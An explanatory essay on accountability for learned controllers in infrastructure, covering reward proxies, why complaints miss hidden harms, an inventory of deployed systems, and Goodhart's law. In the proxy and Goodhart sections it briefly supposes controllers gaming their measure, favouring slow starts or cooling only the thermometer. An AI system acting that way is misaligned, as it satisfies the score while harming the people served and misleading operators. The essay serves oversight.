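# Accountability for learned optimizers in infrastructure that affected people cannot observe

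## What these controllers are, and why complaints do not reveal their failures

A learned controller, sometimes called a learned optimizer, is software that repeatedly chooses settings or actions in a running system, using a rule found by machine learning or automated search. Organisations use them to compress video, cool data centres, schedule computing jobs and network traffic, and dispatch drivers and goods. The operator is the organisation that runs the controller and can change it or switch it off. An affected party is anyone whose service, surroundings or income the controller changes, including people who are not the operator's customers.

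People affected by a controller usually do not know it exists, yet much of the supervision of large organisations, from ombudsmen to regulators' hotlines, starts with a complaint. A controller could make a service slightly worse for millions of people for years without anyone complaining.

### Observation, action, reward

A streaming service cuts a film into pieces a few seconds long and stores each piece in several versions, from small, coarse files to large, sharp ones. While the film plays on a phone, software decides which version of the next piece to fetch. It checks how quickly the last few pieces arrived and how many seconds of film the phone holds in reserve (the observation), then requests one version (the action). A few seconds later, a formula scores the result (the reward). A simple formula might give 4 points for a sharp piece and 1 for a coarse one, and subtract 5 for every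 second the picture froze. This loop repeats for every piece, which means 1,800 times for a two-hour film in four-second pieces.

The decision rule could be a hand-written algorithm, such as one that fetches the coarse version if the reserve falls below ten seconds. To get a learned rule, engineers run a training program that tries variations of a rule on recorded or simulated connections and keeps the changes that raise the total reward. The result may be a short formula or a neural network with thousands of numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason that any engineer had.

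The reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the operator sets the controller to improve in place of what people want. Viewers want to enjoy the film, and no sensor on the phone measures that. Suppose the formula counts frozen seconds only after the first picture appears. A sharp first piece then earns 4 points instead of 1, and the longer wait before the film starts loses no points, so training will favour slow starts. The score rises even though viewers wait longer. This is a proxy failure, a case in which the proxy improves or holds steady while what people want gets worse. If the operator's engineers watch the same score on their dashboard, they will see an improvement.

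### Who answers for the controller

Accountability, following Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. Bovens was writing about European public institutions, so applying the definition to a private company that runs a controller stretches it somewhat, but its terms still apply. The actor is the operator, not the controller, which has no conduct to justify.

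Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences, and some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He deliberately avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress, and an audit office may expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

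The definition excludes several things that operators might offer as accountability. A web page about the energy a cooling controller has saved informs the general public, but no particular forum receives it and it gives nobody a way to ask questions. Such openness may give a forum useful material, but it does not create the forum. Public consultation before a launch does not qualify either, because Bovens treats it as an input to a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

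The duty to explain also covers different things when the rule is learned. An engineer who wrote a rule by hand can point to the line and give the reason for it, but the operator of a learned controller often cannot do this for a single choice. The operator can explain why it picked that reward, what conditions it trained the controller on, what limits it placed on the controller's actions, and why it left the controller running after seeing the results. People made these decisions, and a forum can judge them once it has an occasion to ask.

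### Police patrols and fire alarms

The standard account of how such occasions arise comes from American political science. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress supervises the agencies to which it delegates power. In police-patrol oversight, Congress inspects agencies on its own initiative. Legislators or their staff read documents, commission scientific studies, observe work in the field and hold hearings, all of which is costly (Asya Magazinnik, lecture slides for *Introduction to the American Political Process*, 2020). In fire-alarm oversight, Congress acts when affected people or groups complain. It enables complaints by giving citizens access to information and standing to challenge decisions in court, and by making it easier for them to organise.

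McCubbins and Schwartz thought that legislators prefer fire alarms to patrols because they want to be re-elected, and so seek credit and avoid blame. On patrol, legislators spend time on procedures that may trouble no voter. An alarm directs them to the procedures their constituents care about, where they can get credit for stepping in. Because interest groups do the watching, this kind of monitoring takes little of Congress's time or money, and it also benefits legislators politically. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore argued that Congress will not neglect it, and that the bureaucracy is highly accountable after all.

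A regulator short of staff could find the same logic attractive for learned controllers, but an alarm presupposes someone informed enough to raise it. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) presents a formal model in which a legislature must accept or reject an agency's proposal. The legislature can spend resources to learn the truth directly, listen to a fire alarm, do both, or do neither. In the model, the fire alarm is either the agency itself or constituents who have an interest in the agency's activities and information about them. If the legislature cannot tell beneficial actions from harmful ones, delegation becomes abdication, because the legislature still has the power to punish but does not know when to use it.

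People affected by a learned controller usually have a reason to report its failures but lack the information to do so. The operator has that information, so an alarm system for a controller that others cannot observe tends to rely on the operator's own reports. Lupia and McCubbins point out that the agent, here the operator, may be reluctant to reveal what it knows. Outside informants may misrepresent matters for their own ends. A rival firm, for example, could blame a controller for a fault it did not cause, and a forum with no knowledge of its own would struggle to recognize the claim as false.

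An objection to the 1984 argument also applies here. Magazinnik sets against it the work of the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter, who argues that agencies respond to the procedures Congress imposes rather than simply submitting to them, and that they have the advantage of moving first. Operators have a similar advantage because they usually design the complaint form. If its only choices are "billing" and "no signal", a report of any subtler problem will be filed under one of those.

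### Why affected people stay silent

Susan Leigh Star's 1999 article *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* helps explain why the information is missing. *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (2020) lists the nine properties that Star gives to infrastructure. Among other things, infrastructure sits inside other structures, it supports tasks invisibly, and the people who use it take it for granted. It also changes in modular increments, never all at once, so an operator can replace a hand-written algorithm with a learned controller without users remembering a day when things changed. *Infrastructures as indicators* (2007) quotes the property most relevant to complaints: "The normally invisible quality of working infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks".

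A proxy failure usually leaves the service running. The film plays, the servers are up and the score looks healthy, so the breakdown that would make the infrastructure visible, in Star's account, need not happen. *Now You See It* (2021) also disputes how much a breakdown teaches when one does happen. It contrasts the idea that a technology's function comes from its original design with the idea that constant maintenance and repair sustain it. On the maintenance view, invisibility depends on who is looking, and a controller is plainly visible to the engineers who retune it every month.

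From the outside, three situations need separating, because silence has a different cause in each.

**The person cannot perceive the effect.** When the controller fetches coarse pieces although the connection could carry sharp ones, the viewer sees a slightly soft picture and cannot compare it with what another rule would have delivered. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, call this an unperceived injurious experience. People move past it by "naming", which means telling themselves that an experience has been an injury, and the paper suggests that this step may matter more than any later one. In its example, shipyard workers had assumed that ten years of installing insulation would leave anyone short of breath, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers stopped taking this for granted. Blurry video is a trivial harm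 by comparison, but people take it for granted in much the same way.

**The person perceives the effect but cannot trace it to the controller.** When a film freezes, the viewer blames the wi-fi, the phone, the broadband company or the hour of the evening. For Felstiner and colleagues, a grievance requires "blaming", attributing the injury to someone's fault, and they distinguish it from grumbling about the weather. The response to a frozen film is mostly that kind of grumbling. If the viewer does complain, the complaint may well go to the broadband company, where it counts against the wrong organisation and the operator learns nothing from it.

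**The person is a bystander with no dealings with the operator.** A neighbour on the same shared line is on a video call that breaks up whenever the film software downloads a large piece. The neighbour has no account with the streaming service and will never receive its satisfaction survey. The neighbour probably cannot trace the cause either, but that is a separate problem. People living beside a data centre can hear its fans and know where the noise comes from, and still have no contract or customer number to complain with. Felstiner and colleagues use a much graver bystander case, people living downwind of a nuclear test site. Some have cancer from the exposure, some of those know that they are ill, and the people responsible for the radiation may be manipulating the information from which the rest could learn that they are ill.

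### How many complaints would arrive

The sociologists' last step is "claiming", in which a person takes the grievance to whoever they hold responsible and asks for a remedy. Felstiner and colleagues report that only a small fraction of injurious experiences ever become disputes and that most of the loss happens early. To illustrate the losses at each step with invented rates, suppose that a controller affects 10 million people over three months, that 1 in 100 of those it harms notice, that 1 in 100 of those who notice identify the cause, and that 1 in 20 of those complain.

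| Step | Rate | Controller harms all 10 million | Controller harms 1% of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmed | – | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Notice | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Identify the cause | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Complain | 1 in 20 | 50 | 0.5 |

The expected number of complaints is 50 if the controller harms everybody, but 0.5 if it harms 100,000 people. In the second case, if people decide independently whether to complain, there is about a 61% chance that nobody complains and about a 9% chance of two or more complaints.

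Nor can we infer the number of people harmed from the number of complaints. Fifty complaints would also come from 1,000 harmed people if they all noticed the harm, knew its cause, and complained at the same rate of 1 in 20. The number of people harmed differs by a factor of 10,000 between the two cases, but both produce 50 complaints.

Even if complaining were easier, few of the people harmed would complain. If everyone who had identified the cause complained, the total would rise from 50 to 1,000, which is still one in 10,000 of those harmed. In the smaller case, it would rise from one half to 10. Felstiner and colleagues make the related point that legal reforms such as small claims courts and waived fees help at the last stage, and so reach people who have already got through the earlier ones.

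Real rates would be less uniform than these. People notice severe harm more often than mild harm, and one engineer or reporter who traces a cause and publishes it can quickly raise the second rate for everyone. So complaints probably catch dramatic failures. They miss small, widespread losses and serious losses that fall on a few people who cannot tell what caused them.

Even 50 extra complaints might not stand out from the usual number. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, received six complaints per 100,000 broadband customers in the first quarter of 2026 (*Broadband complaints fall to record low*, 2026). At that rate, a provider with 10 million customers would draw about 600 complaints in the quarter. Another 50 would add 0.5 per 100,000, and Ofcom treats providers as comparable when they differ by less than 1 per 100,000 (*Telecoms complaints data*, 2026). The controller could therefore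 harm every customer of one provider, and Ofcom could still treat that provider as comparable to its rivals.

An analyst who followed a single company might do a little better. If complaints came in independently at a steady rate, a count averaging 600 a quarter would typically vary by about 25 (the square root of 600), so a jump of 50 might be noticed. Spread over a year, at 12 or 13 a quarter, the same 50 would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The expected half a complaint would be undetectable even in a single quarter. The complaints would not be grouped under one label, either. Those about frozen pictures would most naturally join "faults, service and provisioning", which Ofcom already lists as the biggest source of broadband complaints. Ofcom is also moving from quarterly to half-yearly reports, which will make a short-lived jump harder to spot.

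These figures understate the number of complaints because they include only those that reach the regulator. Customers typically complain to their provider first, as Ofcom's *Telecoms and Pay-TV Complaints* (2026) explains, so the operator's own complaints desk has more complaints to search. UK broadband complaints have fallen from a peak of 40 per 100,000 in 2011. The decline probably reflects real improvement in what customers can see, but it is not evidence about aspects of the service that are hidden from them.

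Relying on complaints can also change how the overseen organisation behaves. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) models officials whose superiors supervise them mainly through consumer complaints, and finds that the officials have an incentive to give in to consumers, even wrongly, to avoid a complaint. Where that incentive is strong, the agency's best responses include ignoring legitimate complaints and monitoring more where monitoring is not needed. Prendergast studies public bureaucracy, but an operator under the same pressure would have reason to fix whatever customers complain about and leave the rest. If it also put complaint numbers into the controller's reward, training would favour any rule that shifted poor service onto people who do not complain, such as one that started a viewer's film promptly but made a neighbour's call worse.

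## Listing the controllers and the people they affect

A forum that cannot rely on complaints needs its own inventory of controllers before it can question anyone about them. Asking an operator where it uses AI will produce an incomplete list, because some learned controllers contain no neural network and look like ordinary code. An inspector can get a more complete list by identifying the settings that change automatically, such as a fan speed or the coarseness of a video frame, and asking what chooses each value. If a rule produced by training or automated search chooses the value, the inspector adds the setting to the inventory.

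Each entry records:

- what the controller observes
- what it sets
- how often it acts
- its objective, or proxy
- its constraints, and what enforces them
- its fallback, the simpler control method that takes over when someone switches the controller off
- whom it affects
- who can see the effect

Each line also needs a date and a source, because an operator can replace a controller without announcing it. Nearly all the public information about the systems below comes from operators and their research partners, who explain in some detail how the controllers work but rarely confirm whether they are still running.

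### Compressing video

YouTube compresses videos with programs called codecs, such as VP9, which it uses widely. VP9 needs a quantization parameter for each frame, a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely it stores the frame. A higher number gives a smaller file and a rougher picture. The choices for different frames depend on one another, because bits used for a quiet conversation early in a clip are not available for the football match that follows.

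A hand-written algorithm in libvpx, the open-source version of VP9, makes these choices by default. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) replaced it with a learned controller called MuZero-RC, adapted from a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go. The encoder first collects statistics on every frame of the video, such as how much of the picture moves, then encodes the frames in order. Before each frame, MuZero-RC receives those statistics, the size and quality of the frames already encoded, the type of the next frame and the target bitrate (the number of bits per second the video may use). It returns a quantization parameter.

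At the end of each clip, the controller receives a win or a loss as its reward, based on a comparison with its own past results. For each video and target, the training program keeps a running average of past quality and of past overshoot, the amount by which the bitrate exceeded the target. Suppose the target is 512 kilobits per second, and past attempts averaged 500 with a quality score of 38. A new attempt at 510 with a score of 38.2 wins. An attempt at 530 with a score of 39 loses despite its higher quality, because it exceeded the target and the past average did not. Mandhane and colleagues also tried the more common method of subtracting a penalty for excess bits, but it was hard to tune because no single penalty suits every video and target.

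In tests on 3,062 five-second clips, the better of two versions needed 6.28% fewer bits on average than the libvpx algorithm for the same PSNR, a measure of how closely the compressed pixels match the original ones. The saving was 1.88% with VMAF, a quality measure designed to track human perception. All the clips were low-resolution (480p) and at low bitrates, so the figures may not hold for high-definition video.

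In the tests, the better version of MuZero-RC exceeded the target bitrate in about 16% of cases, against 64% for the hand-written algorithm. It keeps to the limit more often because training rewarded it for doing so, but nothing blocks a choice that will lead to an overshoot. The inventory should record whether a limit is enforced or only rewarded in training.

In production the saving was smaller. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average bitrate reduction of 4% on "a portion of YouTube's live traffic". Kahn's *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (2022), published the same day, cites a DeepMind researcher who said the controller covered most, but not all, of YouTube's videos. Both statements could be true, but they would leave a regulator unsure how many viewers the controller reached. Kahn also reports that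 YouTube's engineers added hard-coded rules for slideshows, which MuZero-RC had handled badly. These are guardrails, which block or correct a controller's action when a stated condition is met, and they belong on the constraints line.

Both accounts date from February 2022, so the entry describes a controller that was running then. Only YouTube can confirm whether the controller still chooses the settings for new uploads.

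The controller affects viewers and the people who upload videos. Unlike viewers, uploaders have the original video. Because libvpx is open source, they could compress the original with the hand-written algorithm and look for differences, but this takes some skill and a reason to suspect a problem.

### Cooling data centres and other buildings

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, which staff vetted and applied. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that staff found this took too much effort, and that by 2018 the software was controlling the equipment directly. An inspector might reasonably have left the system out of the inventory in 2016, but the list would have been wrong two years later, so systems that only recommend settings are worth listing as candidates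 and checking again.

Every five minutes the 2018 system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. The software discards combinations that would break a safety limit and those with low-confidence predictions, then picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's local control system checks the choice against its own limits before applying it. If the controller breaks a limit, the system moves to a neutral state. Staff can also switch from AI control to hand-written rules at any time. Gamble and Gao report an improvement of 12% at launch and about 30% after nine months, measured against the plant's efficiency before AI control.

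It is disputed whether this is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed, because the software might instead use predictive control, which forecasts the result of each option and picks the best. DeepMind researchers later described a reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The label makes no difference to the inventory, because in either case a trained model repeatedly chooses settings in a running plant, but it could matter a great deal for a disclosure rule that mentioned only reinforcement learning.

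That later algorithm ran in commercial buildings and is the most fully documented cooling controller. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested it for three months at each of two sites with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The controller ran chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

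The controller observed 50 measurements and chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its objective was to use as little energy as possible. Each decision went through these steps:

1. The software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfied 59 limits on the settings themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 measurements that had to stay within limits, over the next 15 minutes.
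3. The software removed combinations that it expected to break a limit, and kept a wider margin where the ten networks disagreed.
4. It usually took the remaining combination with the best predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but less certain one to gather data.

Luo and colleagues could guarantee the 59 limits on settings because the software never proposed anything outside them, but the 24 limits on measurements held only if its predictions were right. The building managers had never needed to write their limits down so precisely, and some early combinations left the controller with no permitted action. A hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run, because the effects of that choice last for hours. The networks retrained every day, so the controller kept changing during the trial. The inventory should record whether a controller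 keeps changing after launch and who reviews the changes.

A temperature limit also depends on the sensor used to enforce it. In one case the water in the main supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, but a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F in the pipe. This was within the rules, though an inspector who looked only at the chiller setting would have thought it broke them. A fault in the pipe's sensor would have been more serious, because it would have shifted the real limit without changing the written one.

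The plant's hand-written control program took over as a fallback if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. The research team or Trane could also switch to it by hand, but only Trane could then switch the learned controller back on. Compared with the hand-written program, the learned controller cut energy use by about 9% at the campus and 13% at the mixed-use building.

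Residents of the flats and patients at the clinic could feel if a room was too warm, but would have had little reason to suspect a trial of new software. Anyone who did suspect one would have needed to know whom to ask. Building managers set the limits, Trane supplied the building's control system, and a team from DeepMind and Google trained the controller. At least two organisations could switch it off, so the inventory should name each of them as an operator.

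*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classes these trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. Meta's controller is more likely to be running today. It sets only the flow of air to the servers, using readings of temperature, humidity, pressure and server load. Meta trained it in a physics-based simulator to avoid overheating real servers, and has run it in a pilot region since 2021. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the controller cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average. The 20% figure covers only the fans, which are one part of the cooling system.

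In September 2024 Meta was extending the method to its existing data centres and expected significant savings over the next couple of years. The method is probably in wide use by the end of 2026, although the evidence for this is a two-year-old plan. In hot, dry weather, a data centre with less airflow uses less water, so people who share its water supply have an interest in how well the controller works. They cannot see the controller's settings and would not notice a 4% change in one site's water use.

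*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer deployment in a commercial data centre whose operator worked with Tsinghua University. The controller learned from the plant's past records, without a simulator. In a room with 11 cooling units, it sets the fan speed and water-valve opening for each unit, 22 settings in all. Sensor readings arrive every two to five minutes.

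Its reward subtracts points for fan speed, valve opening and heat. For a sensor at temperature T with a safety threshold ρ, the heat penalty is a weight multiplied by ln(1 + e^(T−ρ)). Before weighting, the penalty is almost zero five degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold, and about 5 at five degrees above it. Because it rises smoothly, a large enough energy saving could in principle outweigh some excess heat. Luo's controller instead removed any option it predicted would break a limit. Zhan and colleagues recorded no violations in 2,000 hours of experiments, about twelve weeks, and saved 14–21% of cooling energy. They note that most data centres still use conventional controllers that engineers tune by hand, so an inspector should not assume that a given building has a learned one.

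### Scheduling computing jobs

Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. Each job needs processor capacity and memory, so when a machine runs out of one, it cannot accept more jobs and the rest of the other goes unused. To reduce this waste, Google used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose many variants of a program and automated tests to select which ones to build on.

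Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print the scheduling rule that the search found. For each machine that could take a job, let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is:

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg gives the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. For example, a job might need 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to machine A. On machine B, it would have left 2 processors and 72 gigabytes free, and much of that memory might have been stranded. Machine A scores higher because of the last two terms of the formula, which add up to 2 when the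 job takes equal shares of both free resources and to more when the shares differ.

This rule is easier to answer for than a neural network. If someone asks why a job went to machine A, an engineer can redo the sum by hand and point to the term that decided it. The engineer can also work out in advance how the rule will treat an unusual job, or change one term and see the effect. With a neural network, the engineer could rerun the calculation but would struggle to predict the score of a job unlike any in the training data. Novikov and colleagues say that Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning partly for this reason and partly because the resulting rule performed better.

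Readable code shows a forum how Borg ranks machines, but not why Google chose this formula. To learn why, the forum would also need the score that guided the search and the simulator that tested each variant on past workloads. The formula ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a poor ranking can waste capacity but cannot send the job to a machine that is unable to run it.

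According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025 and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from the following May, calls the system a core part of Google's infrastructure. It does not mention the scheduling rule but describes others, including policies for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast store of data) and a rule for reorganising stored data in Google's Spanner database. The logistics company FM Logistic also used AlphaEvolve to plan routes, which improved routing efficiency by 10.4% over its previous method and saves more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year.

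AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google. More operators will probably adopt rules produced by this kind of search, and those rules will be hard to find. Once an engineer has copied one into a scheduler, it is a few lines of ordinary code that may not show how it was produced, so an inspector would have to ask.

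### Matching drivers, riders and robots

Lyft gathers ride requests and available drivers for a few seconds and then matches the whole batch together. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a small example. One rider is two minutes from driver B and three minutes from driver A. A minute later a second rider appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. If Lyft has already sent B, the nearest driver, to the first rider, the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If it waits and sends A to the first rider and B to the second, they take 8.

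The learned part is the value the software gives each possible match. For every place and time, the software estimates how much a driver there can expect to earn over the next few hours, and it updates the estimate as trips come in. The value of a match is the fare plus the change in the driver's expected earnings. Suppose a driver is in a part of town where drivers can expect to earn $100. A $20 ride to a suburb where they can expect $70 has a value of $20 + $70 − $100 = −$10. A $15 ride to an airport where they can expect $110 has a value of $25, so the software ranks the cheaper ride higher. (The real formula also adjusts for the length of the trip and the chance of a cancellation.) The software then picks the set of matches with the highest total value.

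Lyft also wanted a rule its staff could inspect. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep neural networks too opaque for such a critical component. They built the estimate as a weighted sum of factors such as area, time and vehicle type, which engineers can plot on a map and check against common sense.

Lyft tested the system in 2021 by switching it on and off for a month. Requests that it could not match to a driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations by 3%, and Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. In late 2021 it introduced the system everywhere it operates, and in 2023 it was still revising its matching algorithm. Azagirre and colleagues do not describe a fallback for emergencies, but the test shows that Lyft could switch back to the older method at the time.

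Riders see their wait times, and drivers see the rides Lyft offers them. Neither group sees the matches the software rejected. A driver who has a bad week cannot tell whether demand was low or the software assigned other drivers a higher value for the same trips.

The Chinese company DiDi has a comparable dispatcher. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that it became the primary way of assigning rides in "one of the major international markets" and raised total driver income by over 1.3% in tests. A driver could not tell from that description whether their city was included.

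In July 2025 Amazon announced DeepFleet, a model that coordinates its warehouse robots, and said it expected the model to improve their travel time by 10%. Amazon's researchers have also described a family of DeepFleet models that learn from records of robot movements to predict where robots will go next. Predictions alone don't control the robots, so the inventory needs to record which software acts on them and whether a person approves the result. Warehouse workers are the people most directly affected, because robots bring goods to their stations and set much of the pace of their work. Workers can see a queue of robots or a gap between arrivals, but they can't see what caused it.

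### Mobile and internet networks

The main learned controllers known to run in mobile networks save energy by switching off cells. A mast often carries several cells on different frequencies, and at night one may be enough to cover the area. The software forecasts traffic, switches off the spare cells when the forecast is low, and switches them back on when traffic returns. Its objective is to save energy, usually within limits on how far connection quality may fall.

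Equipment makers such as Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei sell mobile companies the software that puts cells to sleep, so the company that runs the network may know the controller only as a product feature. Simpler versions are hand-written algorithms with fixed thresholds, for example putting a cell to sleep whenever traffic falls below a set level. An inspector needs to find out whether a network's controller is learned or hand-written. Phone users might notice a slow connection or a dropped call, but could not tell that a nearby cell was asleep.

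Many of the best-known learned controllers for internet traffic are still research systems. Two examples are Pensieve, which chooses video quality, and Sage, a congestion control algorithm, which adjusts how fast a sender transmits data. Park is a set of problems for training such controllers. None of the three belongs in an inventory of running systems unless an operator confirms using it.

### What the operators do not disclose

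The accounts most often omit whether a controller still runs, and where. Gamble and Gao refer to "multiple Google data centres" and Meta refers to one pilot region, but neither names the locations. A local authority could not tell from either account whether a data centre in its area was included.

Operators also say little about how often their safeguards act. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but do not say how often any of them intervened. A controller whose fallback takes over once a year is probably very different from one whose fallback takes over every afternoon. Luo and colleagues are more open, reporting how often the controller stayed within its limits and comparing it with the hand-written program, which sometimes broke them too.

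The objectives are public in outline, but their exact weights often are not. Zhan and colleagues print the full form of their reward, but the numbers in it determine how much heat the controller will trade for energy. The YouTube research paper gives the reward used in the experiments, but an inspector would need to confirm that the production version uses the same one.

Finally, nearly all the published results are averages. Unmatched requests fell 13% across Lyft's markets but could have risen in some neighbourhoods, and a 4% saving across YouTube could have come with worse pictures for some kinds of video. These omissions do not show that anyone is hiding a problem. Engineers wrote most of these accounts for other engineers, and an operator might readily supply the missing details if a regulator asked.

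The table gives a first version of the inventory. "Not stated" means that the public accounts discussed above do not give the information.

| Controller and latest evidence | Observes and sets | How often | Objective | Constraints and fallback | Whom it affects, and who can see the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero-RC, YouTube (in use 2022) | Observes frame statistics and bits used; sets the quantization parameter | Every frame | Beat its own past quality within the bitrate target | Training rewards staying within the target; hard-coded rules for slideshows. Fallback: not stated, though VP9 has a built-in rule | Viewers and uploaders; YouTube can compare versions, and a skilled uploader could try |
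| Google data-centre cooling (in use 2018) | Observes thousands of sensors; sets cooling equipment | Every 5 minutes | Least energy | Two layers of safety checks. Fallback: hand-written rules | Users of Google's services and people near the sites; data-centre staff can see it |
| Commercial building cooling (trials, reported 2022) | Observes 50 measurements; sets 12 controls | Every 5 minutes | Least energy | 59 limits on settings, 24 on predicted measurements. Fallback: hand-written program | Students, residents, shoppers and patients; they may feel the heat but not know the cause |
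| Meta data-centre cooling (rollout under way 2024) | Observes temperature, humidity, pressure and server load; sets airflow | Not stated | Less energy and water | Fixed range of temperature and humidity. Fallback: not stated | Users of Meta's services and people who share the water supply; Meta can see it |
| Commercial data centre with Tsinghua University (experiments, reported 2025) | Observes about 80 values; sets fan speeds and valves | Readings every 2–5 minutes | Less energy, with a penalty for heat | Heat penalty in the reward. Fallback: not stated | The data centre's customers; its staff can see temperatures and energy use |
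| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, Google (in use 2025) | Observes free processors and memory; ranks machines | Whenever a job needs a machine | Less stranded capacity | Ranks only machines able to run the job. Fallback: not stated | Teams whose jobs run on the machines; Google's engineers can see it |
| Lyft matching (in use everywhere since 2021; described 2023) | Observes requests, fares and driver positions; sets matches | Every few seconds | Highest long-term driver earnings in total | One driver per rider in the basic model. Fallback: older method available during the 2021 test | Riders and drivers; each sees their own match but not the alternatives |
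| DiDi dispatch (in use 2022) | Observes ride requests and available drivers; assigns drivers | Not stated | Best expected return from future trips | Steps to reduce cancellations. Fallback: not stated | Riders and drivers in one unnamed market; each sees only their own rides |
| Amazon DeepFleet (announced 2025) | Observes robot positions and goals; helps coordinate their movement | Not stated | Shorter travel times | Not stated | Warehouse workers; they see robots arrive but not how the software routes them |
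| Mobile-cell energy saving (commercial products) | Observes and forecasts traffic; switches cells off and on | Varies by product | Less energy | Usually limits on connection quality. Fallback: cells can stay on | Phone users nearby; the network company can see which cells are asleep |

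## Comparing the controller's objective with what people need

An inventory entry that lists the objective as "least energy" or "best quality" is too vague to check. An inspector needs the formula, because proxy failures tend to start with something the formula omits, represents imprecisely or measures wrongly. The check takes three steps and does not require the controller's code.

1. Write the objective as a formula, with its units, its weights, and the people and period it averages over.
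2. List what each affected party needs, in that party's own terms.
3. Mark each need as covered, missing from the formula, averaged away, or measured badly.

The film-streaming software described earlier has the objective 4 × sharp pieces + coarse pieces − 5 × seconds frozen after the start. Engineers might train it on the average score across all viewers.

| Affected party | Need | Mark | Reason |
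| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viewer | No freezing | Covered | Each frozen second costs 5 points |
| Viewer | Quick start | Missing | The count begins after the first picture |
| Viewer | Good picture | Measured badly | A "sharp" file of a dark or busy scene can still look poor |
| Viewer on a slow rural line | A watchable film | Averaged away | High scores elsewhere outweigh low ones here |
| Neighbour on the same line | A video call that holds up | Missing | The formula covers only the film |

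A mark is a reason to question the operator, who may have a good answer. A guardrail might protect the missing need, or the need might rise and fall with the proxy anyway. But the operator should be able to answer in writing, with evidence, for every need on the list.

### How a proxy stops working

A popular version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. Each mechanism calls for a different check.

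In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus error, so the setting with the highest score tends to have an error in its favour. Suppose true quality and error follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. A setting that scores 4 then has an expected true quality of only 2. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this happens with every imperfect proxy. Higher-scoring settings are still better on average in this simple case, so the main damage is that the operator overstates the gain. Measuring again with a different instrument should reveal the overstatement.

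Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes the system outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits. A cooling controller that learned from a plant's past records could fail in the same way if those records contain no very hot days. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up. The inspector should ask under what range of conditions the engineers checked the proxy, and how often the controller now leaves that range.

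In causal Goodhart, an action improves the measure without advancing the goal, as when a teacher raises grades but the pupils learn nothing more. A cooling controller could do this by blowing cold air at the thermometer while the rest of the room warms up. This could happen without anyone intending it, since training keeps whatever behavior raises the score. A second thermometer elsewhere in the room, which the controller does not read, would show the warming.

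In adversarial Goodhart, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Similarly, a company that sells video compression software can tune it to whichever score its customers use to compare products.

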